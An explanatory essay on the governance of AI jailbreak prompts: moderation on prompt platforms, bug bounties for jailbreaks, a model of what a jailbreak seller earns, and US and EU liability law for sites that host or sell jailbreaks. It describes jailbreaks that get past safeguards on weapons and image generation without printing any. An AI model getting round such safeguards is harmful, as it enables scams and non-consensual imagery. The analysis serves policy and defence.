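Prompt platforms could adopt most of GitHub's procedure. Temporary limits, notice to the author and an appeal would all have improved Reddit's closure of r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Requiring a login to view jailbreaks would also make sense, because it would put off casual visitors.

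The distinction between GitHub and npm is even more useful. A research archive of old jailbreaks resembles a GitHub project. A custom chatbot with a built-in jailbreak, like those researchers found on Poe and FlowGPT, is closer to an npm package because visitors can use it without reading or understanding the instructions. Platforms should apply stricter rules to items that run with one click.

A prompt platform would need to rewrite other parts of GitHub's policy. GitHub defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. A jailbreak that produces a fake nude or a convincing scam letter causes none of these. The platform would have to list the harms it wants to prevent, starting with those that have identifiable victims.

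The test of an active attack is also harder to apply to prompts. GitHub can see when a malware campaign is downloading a file from its servers, but a prompt library cannot see how a prompt is used once someone has copied it. The library would need the model provider to tell it that a particular prompt was appearing in thousands of harmful requests. Providers currently have no standard way to do this, but an email address on each listing, like the contact file that GitHub recommends to its users, would be a simple start.

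Publishing a jailbreak also helps defenders less than publishing a software exploit. When a researcher publishes an exploit after the software's maker has released a fix, thousands of companies can check whether they have installed the fix. Only the provider can change a hosted model, so its customers can do little with a published jailbreak except stop using the model. Researchers who study defences benefit, but a restricted archive would serve them just as well.

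Suppose a university posts 200 old jailbreaks with test results, and a prompt shop sells one of them for $5 as a way to write scam emails. Under an adapted policy, the archive would stay up, but the shop would remove its listing because it advertises a harmful use, even though the text is the same in both places. The university might have to add a login if a provider reported a surge of abuse.

### Who pays for jailbreaks

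OpenAI's first public bug bounty, which opened in 2023, excluded jailbreaks. Model providers have since offered separate rewards for the most serious ones. In May 2025, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak (one that works on many forbidden questions) that got past its protections concerning weapons of mass destruction. That July, OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made ChatGPT's agent answer all ten test questions about biological and chemical dangers.

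Both companies chose who could take part, and OpenAI made participants sign a confidentiality agreement. These conditions exclude most of the amateurs who share jailbreaks on forums, though they make sense for findings about weapons. The rewards are also small by software standards, with Apple's top award 80 times as large. This is probably because an iPhone exploit can give an attacker access to a stranger's phone, whereas most jailbreaks affect only the user's own conversation.

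Researchers can also sell to third parties. In 2024 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, started a programme called 0din that buys flaws in several companies' AI models and reports them to the companies. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models can therefore make one report instead of four. At its launch, 0din offered $500 to $15,000, depending on severity. It is a kind of broker, but it wants the makers to fix the flaws, whereas Operation Zero's customers want them left unfixed.

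*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system, with standard forms for reporting flaws in AI systems and rules of conduct for researchers. Companies would accept reports on a wide range of flaws and promise not to sue or ban people who followed the rules. A shared centre would pass each report to every company it might affect, since flaws in one model often turn up in others.

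The protection from bans may matter more than the money. Testing a jailbreak usually breaks the provider's terms, so an honest researcher risks the same penalty as a fraudster. Someone who expects to lose their account for reporting a flaw has a reason to post it anonymously instead. With a shared centre, every additional recipient could leak the report. The centre could reduce this risk by sending the full text only to affected model providers and giving prompt platforms a way to recognise copies.

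Companies that invite bug reports also have to read them. Apple capped open submissions in June 2026 and introduced a 30-day cooling-off period, though researchers can request a higher quota, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*. d'Antoine calls this a pause in the bounty, but MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026) says the programme still offers its top rewards.

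According to MacRumors, the flood overwhelmed Apple because the company mainly uses people to check reports. Researchers at Bynario said the cap also delayed their reports of dozens of real flaws, according to TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026). AI is also part of the remedy. Apple now uses it to sort submissions and credits Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools with finding some of the almost 90 flaws it fixed in one recent update.

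A jailbreak bounty open to everyone would attract even more submissions, since anyone can reword a prompt and submit it again. Apple partly addresses this problem with Target Flags, markers built into its software. Reaching a flag proves how far an attack got, and Apple can verify this automatically and approve the reward before it has a fix. OpenAI's ten questions similarly replace arguments about whether a jailbreak is serious with a test that the researcher passes or fails.

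### What a seller earns before the fix

A simple model shows how much the speed of a provider's fix could matter to someone selling a jailbreak through a prompt shop:

income = price × (1 − commission) × sales per day × days until the fix

Suppose a jailbreak prompt sells for $5, the shop takes 20% and ten people buy it each day. The seller earns $40 a day, which comes to $280 if the provider fixes the flaw after seven days and $9,600 if the fix takes 240 days, as with the durable jailbreak of 2023. The shop would earn $70 in the first case and $2,400 in the second, so it has a financial reason not to report a popular jailbreak to the provider.

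A one-off bounty of $1,000, which Apple pays for minor reports, equals 25 days of these sales. If the provider normally takes a week to fix such flaws, reporting pays better than selling. If it takes eight months, selling pays almost ten times as much. A provider can make reporting more attractive without raising the bounty by fixing flaws faster.

The bounty also has to be fairly certain. If only one report in four earns the $1,000, reporting is worth $250 on average, less than a week's sales. A seller might try to collect both the sales revenue and the bounty by selling first and reporting later, so the provider should pay less, or nothing, for a prompt that is already in circulation.

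Ten sales a day is optimistic, however. PromptBase's 50 top authors sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months, an average of 3.3 a day each across all their listings. Buyers can also pass on the text. If sales start at ten a day and halve every week as free copies spread, the seller earns $280 in the first week, $140 in the second and $70 in the third, and the total never reaches $560.

| Sales | Fix after 7 days | Fix after 240 days |
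|---|---|---|
| Ten a day throughout | $280 | $9,600 |
| 3.3 a day throughout | $92 | $3,168 |
| Ten a day, halving each week | $280 | About $560 |

In the last row, a slow fix barely raises the seller's income, and a $1,000 bounty pays more than selling however long the provider takes. But a slow fix is still very bad for everyone else, because people can keep using the free copies for 240 days. A seller's income from a jailbreak is therefore a poor measure of the harm it does. The model also doesn't cover the people who gave jailbreaks away on Reddit and Discord, who had no income to lose. Some of them might respond to public credit for a report, which Apple gives alongside its $1,000.

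### Where the comparison breaks down

Exploit buyers have a strong reason to keep quiet. An agency that has paid $250,000 for an iPhone exploit loses its investment if Apple learns of the flaw and fixes it, while someone who has paid $5 for a prompt loses very little by posting it on Discord and may enjoy the attention. The long secrecy that RAND found therefore depended on high prices and few owners, whereas jailbreaks are usually cheap and have many owners.

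Measures aimed at exploit brokers are a poor model for dealing with prompt sales. The United States could sanction Operation Zero because the company makes large deals, advertises publicly and has a known owner. Prompts take little effort to write and pass through many small sellers and free sites, few of which are worth a sanctions investigation. Sellers of stolen or unrestricted access to AI models are better targets, since they need continuing payments and a service that stays online.

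Providers can't simply outbid the market either. The 2023 study found 1,405 jailbreaks, so paying $1,000 for each would have cost about $1.4 million, which OpenAI could easily have afforded. But the offer would have encouraged people to write thousands more, and a fix for one prompt seldom stops every variation of it. Providers should instead pay for each new type of weakness, count all its variations as one report, and test their fix against rewritten versions of the prompt before closing the report.

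Fast fixes do more good for a hosted model than for a phone, because OpenAI can change ChatGPT for everyone at once, while an iPhone fix protects only people who install it. Coruna worked on iPhones running software released in December 2023 or earlier, and criminals were still using it two years later against people who hadn't updated.

Disclosure deadlines also carry over to chatbot platforms, as long as the public report leaves out the malicious chatbots' names and instructions. When FlowGPT didn't reply to a private report of such chatbots in 2023, the researchers could have given it two weeks to remove them, then published only the number still up. That would have put pressure on FlowGPT without helping anyone find the chatbots.

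## United States law on when a platform answers for its users

Under American law, Reddit would probably not have been liable to anyone harmed by a member who used prompts from r/ChatGPTJailbreak, even if it had left the subreddit open for years. The main reason is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which defeats most claims against a website over something its users posted. A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the website itself did something unlawful.

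### What Section 230 protects

Section 230 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so it does not protect the person who wrote a prompt. It covers any service that gives several users access to a server, so a free prompt library gets the same protection as Apple.

The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2021) explains that courts use this rule to reject lawsuits over ordinary editorial decisions, such as whether to publish, withdraw or alter a post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied it even though the company knew about the posts. A site that ignores complaints about a prompt therefore usually has the same protection as one that has received none. The European Union's exemption for hosts, by contrast, depends on the host acting once it knows about the content.

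A separate part of Section 230 protects sites that remove objectionable material in good faith, so a prompt marketplace that deletes a jailbreak faces little legal risk from the person who wrote it.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Section 230 has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property law, some privacy laws and any state law consistent with it. Congress added an exception for certain sex-trafficking claims in 2018.

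The intellectual property exception matters for AI models of real people, because appeals courts disagree about whether it covers state law. The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, limits the exception to federal intellectual property claims. The Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania, let a television presenter sue Facebook in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021) under a state law against using a person's likeness commercially. An actress whose face someone turned into an add-on might therefore have a better chance against the hosting site in Philadelphia than in San Francisco.

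### Whether the site helped to create the problem

Section 230 protects a site only for information that someone else provides, and a site can lose that protection by helping to develop unlawful content. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2008. Roommates.com required people to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children before they could look for a room. It also asked whom they were willing to live with, then used the answers to filter listings.

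The court held that the site had helped create the alleged discrimination through its own questions and filters. The test is whether a site contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. Section 230 still covered a blank box for additional comments, even though some users wrote discriminatory statements in it, because supplying the box was not a material contribution.

A platform that loses Section 230 immunity can still win the case. In 2012 the same court decided that the housing law did not apply to choosing a roommate, and the site won.

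Most prompt sites give authors something like the blank comment box in Roommates.com. FlowGPT's upload form required authors to name a model, but that requirement applied to harmless prompts too. A form that asked authors which crime their prompt could help commit would be much closer to the questions in Roommates.com.

Paid requests are riskier for a platform. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), customers asked a website for other people's confidential phone records, and the site paid researchers to get them. The Tenth Circuit held that the site was responsible for developing the records and denied it Section 230 protection. Civitai has a better argument than Accusearch did, since its users set the tasks and pay one another. But Civitai supplies the currency and the request form, and a court might see little difference between the two sites if Civitai approved a request for sexual images of a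 named woman.

Sites that run a model have another problem, because a chatbot's answer may not count as information from someone else. During a Supreme Court argument in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated text. That was only a remark, but the reasoning is hard to fault. PromptBase probably has stronger protection when it sells the text of a prompt than when a buyer runs the prompt on its site.

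### Recommendations and payments

In August 2024 the Third Circuit decided *Anderson v. TikTok*, a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok showed her a video of a dangerous challenge. The court held that Section 230 protects a service only from lawsuits over other people's speech. It found that recommending the video was TikTok's own "expressive activity" (quoted in TeachPrivacy), so Section 230 did not protect the company.

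Goldman, in *Bonkers Opinion Repeals Section 230 In the Third Circuit*, objects that every site with user content curates it somehow, if only by enforcing its terms of service. If so, the ruling in *Anderson v. TikTok* would leave almost nothing of Section 230. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, thinks the court reached the right result through doubtful reasoning.

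Other appeals courts have ruled the opposite way. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), the Ninth Circuit protected a site that had recommended a drug-related group to a man who then bought fatal drugs through the site. The Fourth Circuit rejected a similar claim about Facebook's algorithm in 2025. In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose denied motions by several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), the court held that the First Amendment protects blocking speech but not recommending it. The ruling concerns free speech, but it makes it less certain how courts will treat rankings.

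The law on payments is just as unsettled. Gamblers who lost money on casino apps sued Apple, Google and Meta, and in 2025 Judge Edward Davila let part of the case continue. He held that Section 230 covers hosting and distributing the apps but not processing payments for gambling currency, according to MediaPost's *Tech Platforms Can't Shake Suit Over Casino Apps*.

The companies appealed to the Ninth Circuit. According to EPIC, an American privacy group that supports the gamblers, the companies say they process payments for all apps in the same way. CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, argues that Congress made no exception for payment services. The gamblers reply that they are suing the companies for profiting from illegal products, regardless of who published them. If the gamblers win, a prompt shop that takes a commission will have less protection than a free library that offers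 the same prompts.

### What the courts and Congress might change

Section 230 has helped small sites most by letting them end lawsuits cheaply. On 10 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit made that less certain when it held in *California v. Meta* that a company cannot immediately appeal a trial judge's rejection of its Section 230 defence. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that services of every size could face long and costly lawsuits. Masnick and Beadon, in *section 230*, also consider early dismissal the law's main benefit.

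A trial judge can still dismiss a weak case at the start, so the ruling matters mainly when the judge gets Section 230 wrong or the law is unclear. For prompt sites, the law is least clear on rankings and commissions.

In December 2025, five Republican and five Democratic senators introduced the *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), which would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, according to Dick Durbin's office (2025). A House bill, the *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act* (2025), would end it after 31 December 2026. Either bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the new Congress meets in January 2027, though sponsors can reintroduce it.

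Repealing Section 230 would make complaints to a site matter more, because courts could again consider what the site knew. A plaintiff would still have to show that the site had broken a law, so repeal would not make every site liable for every jailbreak.

### When helping becomes a wrong

Courts have developed secondary liability, or legal responsibility for someone else's wrong, most fully in copyright cases, where Section 230 doesn't apply. In 1984 the Supreme Court refused to hold Sony liable for people who copied films with its video recorders, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. In *Grokster* (2005), it ruled against companies whose file-sharing software also had lawful uses, because they had promoted it as a way to infringe copyright.

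In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had helped the group by hosting and recommending its posts. The Supreme Court disagreed, because aiding a wrong requires consciously taking part in it to help it succeed, and the companies had treated the group's posts much like everyone else's.

On 25 March 2026, the Court decided *Cox v. Sony*. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. According to the opinion on FindLaw, Cox received 163,148 notices of copyright infringement on its connections in roughly two years. It terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that time, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement identified.

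A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The copyright owner can prove intent by showing that the provider induced infringement or tailored its service to infringement. Knowing about infringement and failing to stop it is not enough.

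Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have kept ordinary aiding-and-abetting liability, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. In her example, someone hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it. Cox knew much less, because a notice identified a connection but not which household member or neighbour had used it.

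Like Cox, a prompt shop usually doesn't know what a buyer will do. But if a buyer writes to ask for a prompt that will help him cheat pensioners, and the shop recommends one, it knows who he is and what he plans to do.

Under copyright law, a company can also be vicariously liable for infringement it didn't know about, if it profited directly from the infringement and could have stopped it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) notes that a lower court rejected this claim against Cox because the company charged subscribers a flat monthly fee whatever they did.

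PromptBase earns money from both commissions and subscriptions. Its 20% commission on a sale is a direct financial benefit from that prompt. Its subscribers, like Cox's, pay a flat fee, so an extra download of an infringing prompt earns it nothing. A plaintiff could still argue that infringing prompts attract subscribers.

### How far Cox reaches

*Cox* is a copyright ruling, and lower courts are still deciding how much it protects websites that store material. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) and Goldman, in *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*, describe these early decisions:

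| Decision in 2026 | What the plaintiff alleged | Contributory claim |
|---|---|---|
| *Grecco v. Twitter*, 31 March | Twitter ignored removal requests for 111 photographs | Continued |
| *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, 5 May | NVIDIA supplied scripts built to download a dataset containing pirated books | Continued |
| *Lee v. SBS*, 9 July | eBay left some listings for infringing karaoke machines active | Dismissed |
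| *Lee v. SBS*, 5 August | YouTube removed only some infringing videos | Dismissed |

The judges had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so none of these decisions establishes that a company broke the law.

The Twitter decision is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, which also involved a company that failed to act effectively on many notices. Goldman suspects that the judge had written most of the Twitter decision before the Supreme Court ruled in *Cox* (*Will Lower Courts Find Ways Around Cox v. Sony?*, 2026). The eBay decision follows *Cox* more closely, but the case was not a strong test because the plaintiff had no lawyer.

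The NVIDIA case could matter more for prompt platforms. NVIDIA said its toolkit had many lawful uses, but the judge looked at the particular scripts. If courts take that approach to websites, a shop with 310,000 ordinary prompts could still face liability over a few items designed only to copy protected work. An important difference is that NVIDIA allegedly built the scripts itself, while a shop's users write its prompts.

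Nobody knows how far the reasoning in *Cox* will extend beyond copyright. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, points out that trademark law still makes a supplier liable if it keeps serving someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing. That is almost the standard the Court rejected in *Cox*, and he expects appeals courts to split over it. Justin Hughes, a law professor, said in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* (2026) that the ruling had made copyright law inconsistent with trademark law. He doubted that deliberately ignoring infringement, which can make a company liable under trademark law, would still be enough for liability under copyright law.

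The Supreme Court's reluctance to hold one party liable for another's wrongdoing may extend beyond *Cox*. White & Case's *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* reports that in June 2026 the Court also refused to allow aiding-and-abetting suits under two human-rights statutes. But most people harmed through a jailbreak would sue for something like fraud, usually under state law. State courts generally ask whether the defendant knew of the fraud and gave substantial help, and *Cox* does not require them to change that test.

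### Laws that might reach the jailbreak itself

Two older federal laws could apply to jailbreak sellers directly, though Congress wrote neither with chatbots in mind.

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical protections on copyrighted works. It also forbids selling a tool that is mainly designed for bypassing them, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. Advertising a tool as a "jailbreak" makes the marketing easy to prove, but it is harder to identify a copyrighted work that the jailbreak unlocks. A ChatGPT user never gets access to the underlying software, and most of the chatbot's answers have no copyright because American law requires a human author.

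A provider's best precedent is probably *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), about a program that played the online game World of Warcraft automatically and evaded the game's detection software. The Ninth Circuit held the program's maker liable because the detection software controlled access to the live game. The court did not require a link to copying, although the Federal Circuit had required one in a case about garage-door remotes. Even under the Ninth Circuit's rule, a provider would still have to explain why a conversation is a copyrighted work, as a game's scenery and sounds are. Microsoft made a claim under this law against Storm-2139, but it could also point to stolen credentials.

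Damages start at $200 per violation. A small seller who sold 70 copies of a $5 jailbreak would earn $280 after a 20% commission, but would owe at least $14,000 if a court counted each sale as a separate violation.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers both intruders and people who exceed their authorized access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police sergeant did not break this law when he took money to look up a license plate in a police database. He used the database for a forbidden purpose, but he was entitled to access it. A person who types a jailbreak into their own ChatGPT account seems to be in a similar position, since they are misusing a system they are allowed to access.

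The legal analysis changes if the prompt makes someone else's AI agent hand over private files, since the attacker had no right to open them. It also changes after a provider has expelled a user. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that a company violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. xAI could therefore strengthen its position against a reseller like Kriminal by sending a formal letter when it closes the account. People who sell stolen passwords are easier to pursue, because the Act forbids trafficking in passwords with intent to defraud.

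Researchers who test AI systems in good faith worry about both laws. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the computer-crime law. But the policy doesn't stop private lawsuits, and checking whether a chatbot will write a scam letter may not count as security research.

Researchers also asked for an exemption from copyright law's ban on circumvention so they could test AI systems for bias and other problems. The Copyright Office recommended against it in 2024, partly because many of their difficulties came from account bans and terms of service, which an exemption would not remove. Such exemptions don't cover distributing tools either. Researchers would probably be helped more if AI companies promised not to sue or ban them, as Longpre and colleagues want.

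### The Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026, sites that mainly host users' content have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and can seek financial penalties, but victims cannot sue a site under the Act.

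The Act's removal duty covers pictures but not the add-ons or prompts used to make them. If someone posts a fake nude on Civitai, the woman shown can have it removed, but she might have to ask again for every new picture made with them.

The Act also covers only nudity and sexual conduct. It probably would not cover the fake picture that Reddit removed under its own rules, which showed a woman in a bikini instead of her sari, or much of what the app stores' bikini editors produce.

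The Act will probably lead cautious sites to delete some lawful pictures, because they have only 48 hours to judge a request and the law gives the person who posted the picture no formal way to contest it. Civitai went well beyond what the Act requires when it cited the Act in banning all depictions of real people.

### When instructions are protected speech

The First Amendment restricts only the government, so OpenAI can forbid jailbreaks and Reddit can delete them. The amendment matters when a legislature bans a kind of prompt or a court orders someone to pay damages for publishing a prompt.

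People may generally publish dangerous information, and even argue for breaking the law, unless they are inciting an immediate crime that is likely to happen. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not liable and had no duty to check the book's accuracy.

In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment did not protect a publisher from a claim of aiding and abetting murder. A man had killed three people after buying the publisher's manual for contract killers, and the victims' relatives sued. For the purposes of an early motion, the publisher accepted that it had intended to help criminals. The parties later settled, so the courts did not decide in that case how the claim would fare if a publisher denied such intent, as most would.

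A seller who advertises a prompt for cheating pensioners is in a fairly similar position to the publisher in *Rice*, unlike a university that archives the same prompt for research.

Cases about computer code complicate the question because a prompt, like code, can be both read and used. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, the Second Circuit agreed that code is speech but still barred a hacker magazine's website from posting a program that unlocked DVDs or knowingly linking to it. The court reasoned that copyright law could restrict the program because of what it did, regardless of the ideas it expressed.

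Lawmakers could use the same reasoning to restrict jailbreaks. But a prompt is easier for an ordinary person to read than a decryption program, and its effect varies by model and can change from day to day. A broad ban would also restrict researchers, as the early export controls on hacking tools did. A federal law on explosives offers a narrower model. It forbids teaching people to make explosives if the teacher intends the lesson to help with a violent federal crime, or knows that a particular student plans one. A law against selling jailbreaks could require similar intent or knowledge.

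### One site in three versions

Suppose an American website called Corkboard hosts 5,000 prompts, 60 of them jailbreaks. A fraudster uses one of the jailbreaks to make a chatbot write convincing fake bank letters, and a retired teacher loses $8,000 to the scam. She can't find the fraudster, so she sues Corkboard.

In the first version, Corkboard only hosts what users post. Section 230 would very probably end her case early, even if she could prove that somebody had complained about the prompt a month before. Without Section 230 she would probably still lose, because storing a prompt among thousands of others falls well short of taking part in a fraud.

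In the second version, Corkboard adds a leaderboard of jailbreaks, ranked by visitors' votes. In California, Section 230 would probably still protect it, because *Dyroff* covers tools that treat all content alike. In Pennsylvania, the answer is uncertain because *Anderson* concerned videos that TikTok chose for one child, and the court suggested that material a user had searched for might be different. Corkboard, by contrast, shows everyone the same list, and people visit it on purpose.

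The ranking alone would not prove that Corkboard meant to help with fraud, since people use jailbreaks for many things, including explicit fiction. Labels could matter more. If Corkboard's staff wrote "best for fake bank letters" above the winning prompt, Section 230 would not protect that label because it would be the site's own words. The label would also be good evidence of intent.

In the third version, Corkboard sells the jailbreaks for $5 and keeps 20%. The teacher could now follow the casino plaintiffs and sue over the payment. The Ninth Circuit's decision in that appeal would matter a great deal, but the comparison is imperfect because those plaintiffs say that selling the virtual chips was itself illegal, whereas selling text usually is not. The teacher would still have to show that Corkboard knew about the fraud and helped with it.

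Her best evidence might come from Corkboard's review. If staff tested the prompt before listing it and saw that it wrote fake bank letters, they could hardly claim ignorance. A marketplace that checked nothing would have a better excuse, which would discourage review. Congress enacted Section 230 partly to stop courts from punishing sites for moderating, and a payment exception could recreate that problem. Courts could reduce the risk by requiring proof that staff recognised a criminal purpose and approved the listing anyway.

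Corkboard might give up long before a court decided any of this. It earns $1 per sale, so an hour with a lawyer could cost as much as it earns from several hundred sales.

Unlike the teacher, OpenAI could argue that Corkboard was persuading customers to break their contracts with OpenAI. That claim might cover all 60 jailbreaks, not just the one behind the fraud. But it is a state-law claim, so the same questions about rankings and payments would arise under Section 230. The statute would not protect Corkboard from federal prosecution in any of the three versions. Prosecutors would need to prove that Corkboard's owners intended to help commit a crime, and a listing that advertised fake bank letters, together with a record of the commission, would be initial evidence of that intent.

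## European Union and United Kingdom duties to remove content and check sellers

In the United States, Corkboard, the imaginary prompt site, could probably ignore a complaint about one of its prompts and keep its legal protection. In the European Union, it would lose that protection if it ignored a complaint about a clearly illegal prompt. In the United Kingdom, it would have had to assess the risk of illegal content before anyone complained. But the EU and UK rules focus on illegal content, and publishing a jailbreak is often legal.

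### What the Digital Services Act requires of a prompt shop

The Digital Services Act is the EU's main law on online platforms. It has applied in full since February 2024 and covers foreign companies that serve the EU market. Every host has some duties. A host that shows users' content to the public counts as an "online platform" and has more duties, and a platform where consumers can buy from traders has more still. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have the heaviest duties.

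| Article | What the company must do | Which companies | Small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Remove illegal content promptly after learning of it, or risk liability | Every host | Included |
| 14 | Publish its moderation rules and enforce them fairly | Every host | Included |
| 16 | Accept and decide reports of illegal content | Every host | Included |
| 17 | Give users reasons for removing or demoting their content | Every host | Included |
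| 20 | Offer a free internal appeal | Online platforms | Exempt |
| 30 | Identify traders before they sell | Marketplaces | Exempt |
| 34 and 35 | Assess and reduce risks to society | Platforms with 45 million EU users | Included if they reach that size |

Article 6 is an exemption from liability, so a host that loses it is liable only if another law makes it liable. The Act also bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor everything users post. Article 7 lets a host look for illegal content voluntarily without losing the exemption for that reason alone, which makes review before listing less risky than it might be in America. But if a reviewer reads an obviously illegal listing and approves it, the marketplace knows about it and can lose the exemption. A marketplace can also lose the exemption by promoting particular offers, as the EU's Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v eBay*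 (2011).

Under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a person reporting a prompt must give its exact address and explain why it is illegal. The report counts as giving the host knowledge of illegal content only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without detailed legal research. A complaint that a prompt breaks OpenAI's terms would not meet that test.

Article 14 matters more for ordinary jailbreaks. PromptBase bans prompts that circumvent a model provider's rules, and the Act requires it to apply that ban diligently, objectively and proportionately. A regulator could object if a shop advertised such a ban and never enforced it. But the shop could then delete the ban, because the Act doesn't require one.

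Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a marketplace to collect a trader's name, address, contact details, identity document and payment account, and to make its best efforts to check them. The trader must also promise to sell only lawful products. Buyers can see the trader's name and contact details, which could deter someone who sells prompts from home. These checks would help trace a fraudulent seller, but they don't cover free libraries or people who sell too casually to count as traders.

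A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and either annual turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million. PromptBase would easily have qualified as a small firm on its early sales. FlowGPT's owner has recurring revenue of $45 million a year, so it almost certainly would not qualify. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $2.7 million for a company with that revenue.

### Two prompts on Corkboard

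The Act defines illegal content as information that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity such as selling a product. Suppose Corkboard sells a general jailbreak that makes a chatbot less likely to refuse requests. One buyer uses it to write explicit fiction and another to write scam letters. The jailbreak's text contains no threat, stolen work or abusive image, and no EU-wide law bans jailbreaks as such. If someone reports the jailbreak, Corkboard can review it, decide it is legal and leave it up.

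EU copyright law restricts tools for removing technical protections, but a chatbot's provider would find it about as hard to rely on as American law. Corkboard is more likely to remove the prompt under its own rules. It would then have to give the author its reasons, but as a small firm it would not have to offer an appeal.

Suppose another listing is written to make an image model produce sexual images of children. EU law treats realistic images of this kind as child abuse material even if no camera was involved. Because the listing is text, its status depends on each country's rules on inciting or assisting a crime, but those rules would very probably cover it. Corkboard could recognise this without a lawyer, so once someone reports the listing, Corkboard must remove it promptly to keep its exemption. The person who reports it may stay anonymous. If Corkboard suspects a threat to a child's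 safety, it must also tell the police.

A prompt for fake nudes of a named actress is less clearly illegal. An EU directive requires every member state to make it a crime, by June 2027, to publish such images without consent if doing so is likely to cause serious harm. The directive covers making an image only if the maker then publishes it, so a prompt for private use may remain legal in some countries.

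Data protection law may fill part of that gap. In *Russmedia* (2025), a false advertisement on an online marketplace presented a Romanian woman as offering sexual services. The marketplace deleted it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court of Justice held that the marketplace should have identified advertisements containing such sensitive information before publishing them, and checked that the advertiser was the woman herself or had her consent. The hosting exemption did not excuse the marketplace from these duties. A listing for sexual images of a named person raises much the same problem, so Corkboard might have to check for such listings before publishing them.

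### What the AI Act asks and of whom

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses one for anything other than personal, non-professional activity. For instance, OpenAI is the provider of ChatGPT, and an advertising agency that uses it to design posters is a deployer. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them against attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Deployers have lighter duties, such as disclosing deepfakes.

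A shop that sells only the text of prompts is neither a provider nor a deployer, because a prompt is not an AI system. But Civitai's image generator and PromptBase's credits for running prompts give customers a working AI service, so either company could count as a provider or deployer for that part of its business.

Sites that host model files could also count as distributors under the AI Act, which are those that make a system available without being its provider. *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German network regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the definition of making a system available as supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity", free or for payment. That could describe Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale warned that treating hubs as distributors would conflict with the rules protecting hosts. The final Act leaves those protections in place, and its specific duties for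 distributors concern high-risk systems, such as software for sorting job applicants.

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a developer who uploads such a model to someone else's repository is its provider. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, which is more than anyone making an add-on at home will use.

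### The ban on systems that undress people

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

A provider can break the ban by supplying a system intended for this purpose, or a general system that foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the preamble to the amendment, safeguards must take account of foreseeable ways around them that need no significant technical modification, which describes many jailbreaks. If someone reports a jailbreak that makes an image generator undress people, the generator's provider must take reasonable steps to fix the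 problem. The preamble doesn't place a similar duty on the shop that sold the jailbreak.

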